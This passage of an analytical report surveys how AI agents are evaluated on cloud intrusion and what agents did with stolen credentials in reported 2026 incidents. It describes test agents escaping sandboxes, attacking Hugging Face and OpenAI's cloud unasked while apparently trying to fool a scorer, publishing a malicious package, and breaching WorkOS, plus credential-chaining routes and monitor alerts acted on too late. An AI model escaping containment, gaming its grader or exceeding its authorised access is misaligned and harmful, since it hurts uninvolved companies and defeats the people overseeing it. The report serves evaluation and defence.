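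Infosec Institute's *CloudGoat* contains seven detailed walkthroughs, and Rhino Security Labs' *Strategic & Technical Blog* has an official series of them. The list by 0x13hrafnulf includes an exercise on policy rollback, the weakness used in the CloudGoat scenario described above. A model's training data could therefore include many descriptions of this flaw even if it doesn't include CloudGoat.

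*Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026) warns that anything publicly accessible on the internet may end up in a model's training data. The effect is hard to measure, but in InterCode-CTF, an older set of capture-the-flag tasks, solutions appeared to have leaked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14.1% of its attempts, possibly because the tasks had been public for so long. That figure comes from a model now several generations old and doesn't carry over to cloud labs. CloudGoat's scenarios have also long been public, though, so they too may be in training data.

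Agents can also look up the answer during a test. *CTFusion* (2026) lists cases in which agents downloaded published solutions from blogs and GitHub during capture-the-flag challenges. A tester can prevent this in a host-based range by cutting off internet access, but an agent in a CloudGoat scenario has to reach AWS, so the tester needs a filter that allows only those requests.

The program that installs Pathfinding Labs copies the whole repository, including the attack scripts, into a folder on the computer that runs it. If the agent works on that computer, it can read the scripts. A model could also recognise a lab from its naming and recall the solution instead of working it out. For example, the starting user in one of the Pathfinding Labs has "pathfinding" in its name, and CloudGoat's secrets begin with "cg".

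Researchers have tried several remedies. *CTFusion* tests agents on live competitions with unpublished challenges. *Hackers or Hallucinators* describes a benchmark that excludes tasks from the training site HackTheBox because so many solutions are public. The paper also mentions unusual strings that builders put in test data to check later whether a model has trained on it. These strings wouldn't help much with CloudGoat, because bloggers who explain its scenarios have no reason to copy them.

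A tester who has only public labs could start, with little effort, by changing the names and rearranging the permissions. Leaving the original flaw visible but harmless would be better still, since an agent that tried the published attack anyway would show that it was repeating a memorized solution.

### Small accounts with many weaknesses

Each Pathfinding lab has one defined attack path, many CloudGoat scenarios have several, and IAM Vulnerable has 31 in one account. That is roughly one path for every eight IAM resources, so an agent that tried permissions almost at random might well find one. A company's account could have a single dangerous permission among thousands of harmless ones. A high score on IAM Vulnerable is therefore good evidence that a model understands AWS permissions, but not that it can search a large account.

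*Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, by SpecterOps, which sells large ranges, claims that condensed scenarios favour AI models and that models struggle with long chains of attack steps. The claim about long chains looks weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's 32-step corporate attack. The claim about condensed scenarios still applies to most of these labs, because a scenario with three users and two roles contains very little irrelevant detail for a model to ignore.

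Active defenders are also rare in these labs. CloudGoat has one scenario in which the learner must read two secrets without setting off alarms, and it takes more preparation than the others. CloudGoat's maker has published a blog post explaining how to avoid detection in that scenario. In most of the other scenarios, an agent could get full marks by trying every possible request in a few seconds, even though a company with decent monitoring might lock it out. In labs that use real AWS accounts, testers could keep the existing scenarios and score the agent afterwards on how much suspicious activity it left in CloudTrail, because AWS records control-plane requests whether or not anyone is watching.

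## How have AI agents performed when tested in cloud environments?

AI agents have reached data they weren't supposed to see in at least two tests on real cloud platforms, and in one they used a flaw the platform's owner didn't know about. Neither test has a published failure rate. Wiz's public scoreboard gives success rates for many models, but it has only 20 cloud tasks. In much of the other research, agents investigate a cloud environment for its owner rather than try to break into it.

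### A route that nobody had planted

The public labs contain deliberate mistakes, usually with a published solution. AISI avoided both problems by testing models on its own research platform, which runs on AWS. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise on the platform's staging deployment, a separate copy where developers try out changes before releasing them to users. The copy held no real data, but its defences matched those of the live platform, and the flaws the models found applied to both.

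AISI assumed an attacker who could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine with an ordinary researcher's access. The agent then had to cross a permission boundary, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. At Tolland, the equivalent would be an intruder who has taken over one engineer's cloud machine and is trying to reach a colleague's work. Like AISI's ranges, the test did not cover how the attacker got in.

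The teams tried three methods. A commercial coding agent read the platform's private source code, as a security reviewer would. An autonomous agent, built with AISI's open-source testing framework Inspect, explored the staging environment. A security researcher directed a model, approving each action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand while the model kept searching.

Reading the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of them exaggerated the danger. Some described trade-offs AISI had made deliberately, and others did not account for protections elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to judge which problems were real.

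The other two methods both revealed a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. It let the agent raise its own privileges and, in five linked steps, reach other users' workloads and data without any action by those users. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using less than £150 of tokens.

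That £150 is the cost of one success. AISI doesn't publish the number of attempts or failures, or a score for each model, so readers can't calculate what a typical success would cost. But the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, including every failed attempt with every model and method, but excluding staff time. AISI also doesn't describe the five steps, so it isn't clear how many used AWS permissions and how many used weaknesses in the machines.

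AISI says the attack needed skills similar to those its cyber ranges assess, since the agent had to combine several techniques into one route. This is plausible, but the case study doesn't include results for each model, so it can't show that a range score predicts success in a cloud account.

The exercise also tested two real monitoring systems, which most of the labs and ranges lack. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't say whether any of the five successful steps caused an alert, or whether a defender who saw the alerts could have stopped the agent in time.

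Other parts of the UK government have tried the code-reading method on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search public code. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. That figure understates the cost of a useful finding, because some of the weaknesses were already known and under control, and people still had to check the results. The teams found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they chose.

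One finding from the hackathons shows how an intrusion into a cloud account could start, although the hackathons didn't include such an intrusion. In a repository that supports an important government service, an outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed code change and make an automated workflow run their code. They might then have been able to take the tokens the workflow used. The centre found no sign that anyone had done so. The Drift thefts also began on a development platform.

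### From one instruction to stolen data

In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published a test of Zealot, a set of AI agents it had built to attack cloud environments. A supervising agent receives the goal and assigns tasks to three specialists: one maps networks, one attacks web applications, and one uses stolen cloud credentials. Each specialist is given only its current task, while the supervisor keeps a record of everything found. Unit 42 chose this design because agents working without a central supervisor had repeated each other's work or interfered with each other.

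The team placed Zealot on a virtual machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses. They told it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, without saying how. Zealot found a second private network connected to its own. There it found a web application vulnerable to server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that AgentCyberRange also tests. Zealot used the flaw to obtain the access token of the server's service account, which goes further than AgentCyberRange requires.

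The token let Zealot list the datasets in BigQuery, and it picked one labelled "production". When Google Cloud denied it read access to the data, Zealot created a new storage area and exported the table there. It couldn't read the storage area either, so it gave itself a role that could. None of these last steps exploited a software flaw. The service account had permission to export the table and to change who could read the copy, and Zealot worked out that it could combine these permissions to read the data. Tolland's token intruder had to reason the same way to see what the build script's permissions allowed.

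Zealot also added its own login keys, without being asked, to a virtual machine it had taken over so that it could return later. Host-based ranges test this kind of persistence.

Unit 42 evidently ran Zealot several times, because it describes different routes and several occasions when the agents got stuck in a loop and a person had to step in. For example, the network specialist agent often spent a long time examining an interesting-looking address that a human observer could immediately see was irrelevant. Unit 42 doesn't say how many runs there were, how many succeeded or how many needed help. The successful run therefore shows that a group of agents can complete this kind of theft in a prepared environment, but not that they can do so reliably or without human help.

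Unit 42 doesn't name the models, so a later test couldn't show whether newer models do better. It warns that AI agents can find and combine misconfigurations in seconds, but gives no timings for Zealot. The environment apparently had no defenders. The report also recommends several of Palo Alto Networks' own products.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Some companies claim much stronger results. Lagonsin (2026), in *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds*, reports that Skyhawk Security's attack tool started with a low-privilege role and took control of a financial company's entire AWS organisation. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) adds that, according to Skyhawk, the financial company had followed good security practice, the tool used only correctly configured permissions, and the attack triggered no alerts.

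Skyhawk sells the tool, and the customer is unnamed. The claim that there was no misconfiguration also depends on what counts as one. If a set of permissions lets a minor role take over the whole organisation, that is a serious mistake, even if each permission looks reasonable alone. The speed is weak evidence of the AI's ability, because any script can carry out a known series of requests in seconds. It would be more useful to know how long the tool took to find the route and how much information it had about the account beforehand.

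CipherWatch's *AI Agents Can Autonomously Compromise Cloud Infrastructure With Minimal Human Oversight* (2026) reports that agents completed 71% of multi-step attacks in a realistic AWS environment, in a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and ETH Zurich. This would be the best academic evidence on the subject, but the article doesn't name the authors or the paper, and no matching paper seems to be public. The 71% figure shouldn't count as evidence unless one appears.

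### Twenty tasks, three attempts each

Wiz has published cloud success rates for many models. Its *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes 257 challenges in five areas: finding unknown flaws, recognising known flaws in code, attacking APIs, attacking websites, and exploiting cloud misconfigurations. The cloud tasks cover AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, and the agent proves success by capturing a flag.

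The leaderboard in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* lists only 20 cloud tasks. At the end of August 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, running in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, had the best cloud score, solving eight tasks (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code solved seven, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. These differences mean very little with so few tasks. Even if the 20 were a random sample of cloud attacks, solving eight would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

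Each agent also gets three attempts at every task, and Wiz counts the best. If all 20 tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 40% would mean a success rate of about 16% per attempt. Allowing three attempts can be realistic, because an intruder with a stolen key can often try again unless a failed attempt alerts someone who then revokes the key.

The program that runs the model greatly affects how many tasks it solves. Gemini 3 Pro solved eight cloud tasks in Gemini CLI, six in Claude Code and three in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved two in OpenAI's Codex and none in Gemini CLI. A low score may therefore mean that the model and the program work poorly together. The leaderboard also doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models on AISI's ranges.

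It's unclear how closely these tasks resemble a real cloud account. According to the leaderboard, the agents run in containers without internet access, so they can't reach AWS or any other provider. Wiz gives them the providers' command-line programs, which suggests that the isolated network contains either an imitation of each provider's interface or data saved from a real one. Neither the leaderboard nor the announcement specifies which. An imitation may accept requests that the real provider would refuse, or lack a service that an agent needs to take an unexpected route.

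The isolation does stop agents from looking up solutions, and Wiz changes some flags between sessions so that an agent can't repeat an old answer. These precautions are sensible, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* concludes that cloud exploitation is "still out of reach" for AI agents. That seems too strong, since one agent solved eight of the 20 tasks, and it doesn't fit AISI's experience with its own platform. It would be fairer to say that most agents failed most of these tasks and did much better in other categories. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 90% on API attacks and 30% on cloud attacks. The overall ranking is less useful than the category scores. Wiz says the overall figure is the average of all five categories, but Opus 4.8's four listed scores would put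 its average above the reported 39.2% even if it scored zero in the fifth.

*AI Agents vs Humans*, an earlier study by Wiz and Irregular, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 10 challenges modelled on real flaws. In one, which overlaps with Zealot's attack, a website flaw exposed an AWS server's credentials. When the researchers told the agents which website to attack, all three models solved the same nine challenges, according to SC Media. The AWS challenge was among those they solved less reliably, with success rates between 30% and 60%. The agents did worse when they had to search all the websites themselves. These models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but an intruder in a large company would also have to search without a specified target.

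### Which parts of a cloud intrusion the tests cover

The main attack tests cover only some of the routes that real intruders use. In the table, "not described" means the published account doesn't mention the component.

| Test | Control plane | Identity provider | Stolen SaaS tokens | Monitoring | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's staging platform | Real (AWS) | Not described | Not described | Two systems | Not published |
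| Zealot | Real (Google Cloud) | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not published |
| Wiz's cloud tasks | Several providers, probably imitated | Not described | Not described | Not described | At most 40%, best of three |

No test in the table has an agent take a token from a supplier and use it in a customer's SaaS tenant, as the Drift thieves did. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests SaaS integrations, using imitations of services such as Gmail and Slack, but the AI agent is the victim. An attacking program sends it misleading content and rewrites that content after each failure. The 215 scenarios test how easily an assistant with access to a company's mail can be tricked into misusing that access, not whether an agent could break into the mail system.

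Researchers have done far more work on machines and websites than on the cloud. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) sorts specialised attack agents into those that gain higher privileges on one machine, attack company networks or attack web applications. Each of the remaining fields has only one dedicated system. The survey also describes a program, not based on a language model, that found 16 known ways to gain privileges on servers rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. This test measured control of a machine rather than of a cloud account.

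*TAC* (2023) includes 2,500 examples of dangerous cloud permissions, compared with Wiz's 20 cloud tasks, but they are meant for training and testing tools that detect such mistakes. To use them to test attacking agents, a tester would have to create the accounts, give the agent a starting credential and check what it did with it.

### Tests in which the AI investigates

In several tests, agents answer questions a defender would ask, using data about a real or realistic cloud environment. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks in a fictional company's Azure tenant and saved the logs in a database. The agent receives an alert and has to trace the attack to some other detail, such as the account involved in a later step. The test has 589 questions, and the evidence is spread over 57 log tables.

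The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned an average reward of 0.606. A wrong answer can earn part of a point if it contains a detail from the path to the right one, so this average is not the share of questions answered correctly. Opus 4.5 earned 0.825 on the takeover of an email account but 0.514 on an intrusion that stole a key from a company's sign-in server, an attack similar to the hybrid one in Microsoft's SimuLand.

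Sola Security, which sells an AI security agent, has tested agents on cloud identities and permissions. In *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues (2026) asked Sola's agent 77 questions about a working company environment that used AWS, Okta and Google Workspace. One question was whether any policy allowed every action on every resource. A panel of five experts gave the agent an average score of 0.84 and judged 77% of its answers fully correct.

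Questions that involve several systems are harder. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 questions about an environment with eight platforms. In one example, the agent has to find a former employee in the personnel system, match them to an Okta account, and discover that they still have AWS permissions. The systems use different names for the same person, so the agent has to work out which records belong together.

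Without prepared information about the databases, the four models scored between 0.53 and 0.58. With full information, including Sola's map of how records relate across systems, they scored between 0.69 and 0.78, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring highest. An intruder with one stolen token wouldn't normally have such a map, so the lower scores are more relevant to attack. Without help, Opus 4.8 correctly answered whether something was wrong 74% of the time, but it often couldn't name the right accounts.

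These scores are somewhat uncertain. Yavin and colleagues used two models to judge the answers, one of which, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also being tested. They also report two different scores for GPT-5.5 with full information, 0.69 in the main comparison and 0.74 in the detailed results.

The most recent Sola test put two of its agents closer to an intruder's position by having them explore a live AWS environment through its command-line interface. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra read-only credentials and 28 tasks, such as finding every role that can read the company's storage. They compared the two with Sola's own product, which queries a prebuilt model of the environment.

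The researchers pooled the three systems' findings, weighted them by severity, and scored each system on the share it found. Sola's product scored 0.549, Claude Code 0.340 and Codex 0.281. Findings that all three systems missed don't affect the scores, so even 0.549 may overstate how complete the answers were. Sola designed the test and had an obvious interest in the result, but the reported failures are specific enough to be informative. In one task, Claude Code checked 40 of roughly 5,000 storage areas and reported that none had an access policy of its own. In fact, 65 of the roughly 5,000 had a policy that let anyone read them.

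### Why these scores are weak evidence about attack

That mistake would be serious for a defender, who needs to know about all 65 open storage areas, but an intruder may need only one. If Claude Code had picked its 40 at random, it would have had about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 65. The same incomplete search could therefore get a very low score in Goldberg and colleagues' test and still give an intruder a fair chance of stealing something, so agents that score badly on these tests may be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

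A good score may also exaggerate what an agent could do as an intruder. The agent starts with access to the data, often to far more than a stolen token would open, and is told in the question what to look for. It only has to read, so it never has to decide whether to change a permission, recover when the provider refuses a request, or keep its access after someone revokes a key. In ExCyTIn-Bench and the two earlier Sola tests, the agent queries a database, so a clumsy search doesn't alert anyone, whereas repeated attempts to assume credentials did alert someone in AISI's exercise.

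Safety training can widen the gap between the two kinds of score. A model may explain a dangerous permission to its owner but refuse to use it, just as Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue some of its attempts in AgentCyberRange. Its attack score would then be low even if it understood the permission. That score would be useful for judging the model as sold, but it wouldn't show what someone could do with the model after removing or getting around the refusals.

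*Dearbhadh* (2026) tests language models on Kubernetes security with a quiz, two practical configuration tests and an attack test, which allows a rough comparison between knowledge and attack ability. On its *Leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 comes first in the quiz but sixteenth in the attack test, while Claude Opus 4.6 comes eighth in the quiz and first in the attack test, so the quiz results would have wrongly predicted which was the better attacker. Claude Opus 4.7 also beats GPT-5.5 in the attack test, although GPT-5.5 did better in AgentCyberRange. Different agent programs or refusals could explain much of this, and a Kubernetes cluster is only one part of a cloud environment.

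## What did AI agents do with cloud credentials in real incidents?

AI agents broke into several real companies in 2026 and used the cloud keys, cluster credentials and access tokens they found. Criminals or spies ran some of the agents, and others had gone outside the limits of a test. The companies had real control planes, real identities and staff who could respond, which most of the cyber ranges lack.

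News coverage tends to use "AI breach" for three kinds of incident: an agent chose the steps of the attack, a person used AI for one part of the work, or a thief with no known AI help stole keys to AI services. Only the first kind is direct evidence of what agents can do in a cloud.

### From 14 leaked tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents escaped the isolated test environment through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers. Nobody had asked them to attack a company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted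 for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on 10 July. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers processed data. The server returned its own settings, and within half an hour live credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and public cloud were on the board.

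The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine 11 hours later, using a second flaw. AgentCyberRange counts captured hosts, so it would have given them no points for those 11 hours, even though they already held working cloud credentials.

Once they could run commands, the agents collected many more credentials:

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
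| Servers' temporary cloud credentials | The service that gives each rented server its credentials | Acted as the server |
| A processing server's service-account token | The server | Read a secret that opened Hugging Face's cluster-access tool, which listed about 54 destinations |
| VPN key | Cluster secrets | Joined an outside machine to the company's private network |
| Code-repository key | Cluster secrets | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one |
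| Token-signing material | Production systems | Forged a token and downloaded a 731 MB private file |
| Messaging-platform tokens | Production systems | Checked that they worked |
| Identity-provider token | Cluster secrets | No recorded use |

The agents got in through ordinary software flaws, then advanced mostly by using credentials and permissions. For example, they used Kubernetes permissions to gain root on a production machine and forged a token with stolen signing material, as Storm-0558 did. They went from running code in one container to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

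A host-based range could reproduce the flawed data-processing server, but it would need a cloud, a cluster, a VPN and a code-hosting service to reproduce what followed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the recovered actions. About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions fall on 11 and 12 July, when the agents were moving through the clusters and the internal network. An action can be as trivial as listing a folder, so the count shows where the agents were most active but is weak evidence of which steps were hard.

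One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for a wider view of the cluster and for the cluster's secrets. Other agents got further because they had found a more powerful credential elsewhere, and they could use the message board to share what they found. The incident is therefore evidence about hundreds of cooperating agents, and a single agent with one token might well have got no further than that refusal.

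The agents took little, considering what they could reach. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. Hugging Face believed that they were looking for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents had a narrow goal. The production database passwords and dozens of third-party API keys that they also collected would have been more useful to an intruder looking for money.

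The broad outline is well supported, because the two companies reconstructed it separately. On 16 July, before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the flaws in data processing, the stolen cloud and cluster credentials, and the movement between clusters. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. The detailed list of credentials comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how the incident is described. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise.

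### 956 secrets in OpenAI's own cloud

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in another test run got into OpenAI's own cloud. They ran on a different internal model and started from a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, they stole tokens for its build system from a machine's disk and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from its secret-storage service, including credentials for the sensors of its security-monitoring tool.

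The agents also changed cloud resources through the control plane. They created public load balancers (services that pass internet traffic to internal machines), which may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems. They also tried to attach a copy of a server's disk to a container they controlled, which failed, but they succeeded shortly afterwards with another container. A cloud intrusion requires this kind of work, and the Wiz tasks and the public labs test it only in small pieces.

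The agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get root access on the underlying machine. In OpenAI's list of events, this comes more than an hour after they read the secrets, so they may not have needed root access to read them.

At 12:03, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests, the kind of trace that Tolland's token intruder left in CloudTrail. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. AISI's exercise left open whether defenders could act on an alert in time, and in this incident OpenAI's staff acted too late to protect the secrets.

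### A package that ran on 15 systems

In the case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an agent obtained credentials without breaking into anything first. According to SC Media's summary, the agent was running Claude Mythos 5 and working on a test whose setup instructions mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The agent created a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

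One of those systems was a security scanner, which exposed credentials when it installed the package. The agent used those credentials to enter a security vendor's internal systems. It had started from a public software index and got in through a machine it had never scanned or attacked directly. AgentCyberRange leaves out this supply-chain route.

SC Media doesn't report what kind of credentials these were or what the agent accessed with them. They may have given access to a cloud account or to just one server, so the case is better evidence about supply chains than about control planes.

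### Six hours in a victim's cloud

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a campaign that Google's threat-intelligence group reported in September. An attacker, suspected to be financially motivated, had already got into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used an AI coding chatbot to build a set of cooperating agents there. The attacker planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned other organisations for vulnerabilities, collected thousands of credentials, solved technical problems as they arose and changed their IP addresses. Google says none of these stages needed manual intervention.

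The agents used the victim's cloud to scan other organisations. The requests looked less suspicious to those organisations because they came from a legitimate company's addresses. None of the labs gives credit for using a cloud account this way, since they all score what the agent takes from the account itself.

The attacker had prepared written playbooks telling the agents how to carry out each part of the campaign, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the agents planned it. Biometric Update doesn't explain how the attacker first got into the cloud, or whether the agents used the credentials they stole. Google also found a server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, but the article doesn't connect it with the six-hour campaign.

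### ARTEX and the autumn breaches

Many of the later cases involve ARTEX, a free security testing program in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. It appeared on GitHub on 26 July. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) collects what several security companies have seen attackers do with it.

Microsoft's observations most closely match the surfaces missing from the ranges. Since August, attackers have used ARTEX to search GitHub for leaked secrets and try them. With the valid ones, the agents entered Azure and Microsoft 365 tenants and stole storage keys, AI service keys and the contents of Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets. In one case, the theft came five minutes after the search began. Microsoft describes no software flaw, and as in the Snowflake thefts, the whole intrusion consisted of finding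 a credential and knowing what it opened.

A Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX in the compromise of a supplier, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. This is the closest incident so far to an AI-run version of the Drift thefts. Help Net Security doesn't report how many sign-ins succeeded, or whether the group used tokens, passwords or something else.

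A security researcher was evaluating the AI agent ARTEX when, by his account, it left its test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that sells tools to software developers. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that an outside investigation firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs, which makes his account more credible. How the agent got out of the test environment has not been published. Getting into the application took little skill, because WorkOS had left the application's API open to the internet and a predictable development credential active in production. The agent first got access on 25 October and copied data in bulk on 30 October, when WorkOS noticed.

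Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, made a similar mistake. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the attacker, who used ARTEX, entered a test system through a monitoring dashboard that still had its default administrator password. The attacker found machine credentials there that also worked in production, and used them to reach the database network. Chainstack took five days to cut off access. The company hasn't made clear how much of this the agents decided for themselves.

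The breach at Railway, which hosts applications, needed more skill. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* describes an intruder who exploited an unknown flaw to read a build credential. An internal system wrongly accepted that credential, which let the intruder copy Railway's source code. The intruder used the code to find a misconfigured identity setting, then used that setting to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' environment variables. The stolen data came from up to about 100,000 workspaces and included linked-account tokens for 1,852 users, some of them GitHub OAuth tokens. Railway says that evidence pointed to AI models without safety restrictions. It hasn't published that evidence, so AI's role is doubtful, though the breach is still a good example of a cloud intrusion.

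### People who used AI for one step

Security researchers at Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts in July, using AI to write the exploit, which is the part of the attack that a host-based range would test. They had found an image-processing flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's discussion forum. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't write a working exploit for the flaw, but Claude Opus 5, released that evening, had written a working one by the next day.

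The exploit gave the researchers control of the forum server, where they found users' sign-in tokens. The tokens unexpectedly also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to the company's private code on GitHub. To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, then reported the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* says that they did everything after the exploit by hand. The case therefore shows that forum tokens could lead to OpenAI's private code, but it is no evidence that Claude could have found that route.

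CrowdStrike saw VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group, use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A person directed the agents at important decisions.

### When AI keys are the loot

Northflank and Trigger.dev, which host software for developers, often appear beside WorkOS in reports of AI-linked breaches. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links the companies to two trends, the theft of AI access tokens and the use of AI-assisted attack tools. A reader could easily conclude that AI agents attacked all three.

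Northflank told customers to treat all their environment variables as compromised, and some found that strangers had used their AI keys, according to menow.fr's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation*. Those stolen keys are the published link between the incident and AI. Northflank's investigation was still open at the end of October. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) mentions Trigger.dev only as a name on Wiz's list of at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no common flaw behind the incidents and not enough evidence to blame one group.

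Thieves want these keys because they can run expensive models at the owner's expense or resell the access. In two cases that Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes, then waited days before using it heavily. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports charges of up to $1 million in cases that Mandiant handled. The intruders usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service-account key or a session token. These thefts are further evidence that intruders use the routes the ranges omit, but they don't show that an AI agent can use them.

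### Successes without a count of failures

The well-documented Hugging Face attack is enough on its own to show that AI agents can turn a stolen server credential into control of a cluster. Estimating how often they would succeed requires knowing how many attempts failed, and neither victims nor attackers normally publish failures.

The VAPOR PANDA campaign is a rare case in which the number of targets is known. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers did further work inside nine of the 200 or more targeted organisations, or at most 4.5%. This percentage can't be used as a success rate for agents because CrowdStrike may have missed some intrusions, the person steering the agents may have helped them succeed in others, and some organisations may have been counted as targets after only a quick scan. Help Net Security also doesn't report how many of the nine intrusions involved cloud services.

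The evidence from the five-minute theft from a Microsoft tenant has the same weakness. It doesn't show how many leaked secrets the agents tried before one worked, or how many tenants they failed to get into.

METR has published an account of a failed attack. In May, attackers who made heavy use of agents targeted its public systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. They tried passwords stolen elsewhere, attempted to obtain OAuth grants and tried to phish staff. METR found no evidence that they reached anything sensitive. They also probed a database interface with a real flaw but apparently didn't notice it, and an independent researcher later found and reported it. METR had a reason to publish this because it studies AI risk, but most companies that repel an attack have no such reason, and many wouldn't know that the attacker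 was an AI agent.

Identifying an AI attacker is hard even after a successful intrusion. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a case from May in which the security firm Sysdig concluded that an agent had taken two cloud credentials from a server, used them to fetch a login key from an AWS secrets store and copied a database, all in under an hour. But a person with a good script could work that fast. Hugging Face and OpenAI could be sure that AI agents were responsible because they recovered the agents' own records, which victims rarely get. Victims may also prefer to blame an AI because that sounds less embarrassing than admitting they left a default password in place.

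The known victims are also a skewed sample. WorkOS and Chainstack had security gaps that a careful company would have closed, so their cases don't show how the same agents would have done against strict access rules and a quick response. The published accounts of the ARTEX cases don't name the models behind the agents, so nobody can check how well those models had scored on a cyber range.

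## Why are these systems hard to put in a range, and how can it be done?

A range builder can install Windows Server and keep that copy unchanged for years, but can't do the same with Entra ID, the AWS control plane or the Salesforce customer database, because Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce run them only on their own computers. To include one of these services, a builder can rent a real account, use an emulator (a program that answers requests much as the real service would) or write a simpler mock service.

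### Real accounts, emulators and mock services

In a real account, permissions work correctly because the provider accepts or refuses each request. A real account also reproduces the provider's delays, such as the minutes Exchange can take to enforce a sign-in revocation, and produces the logs a real defender would read. But it costs money, needs an internet connection, and is subject to rules that the tester doesn't set.

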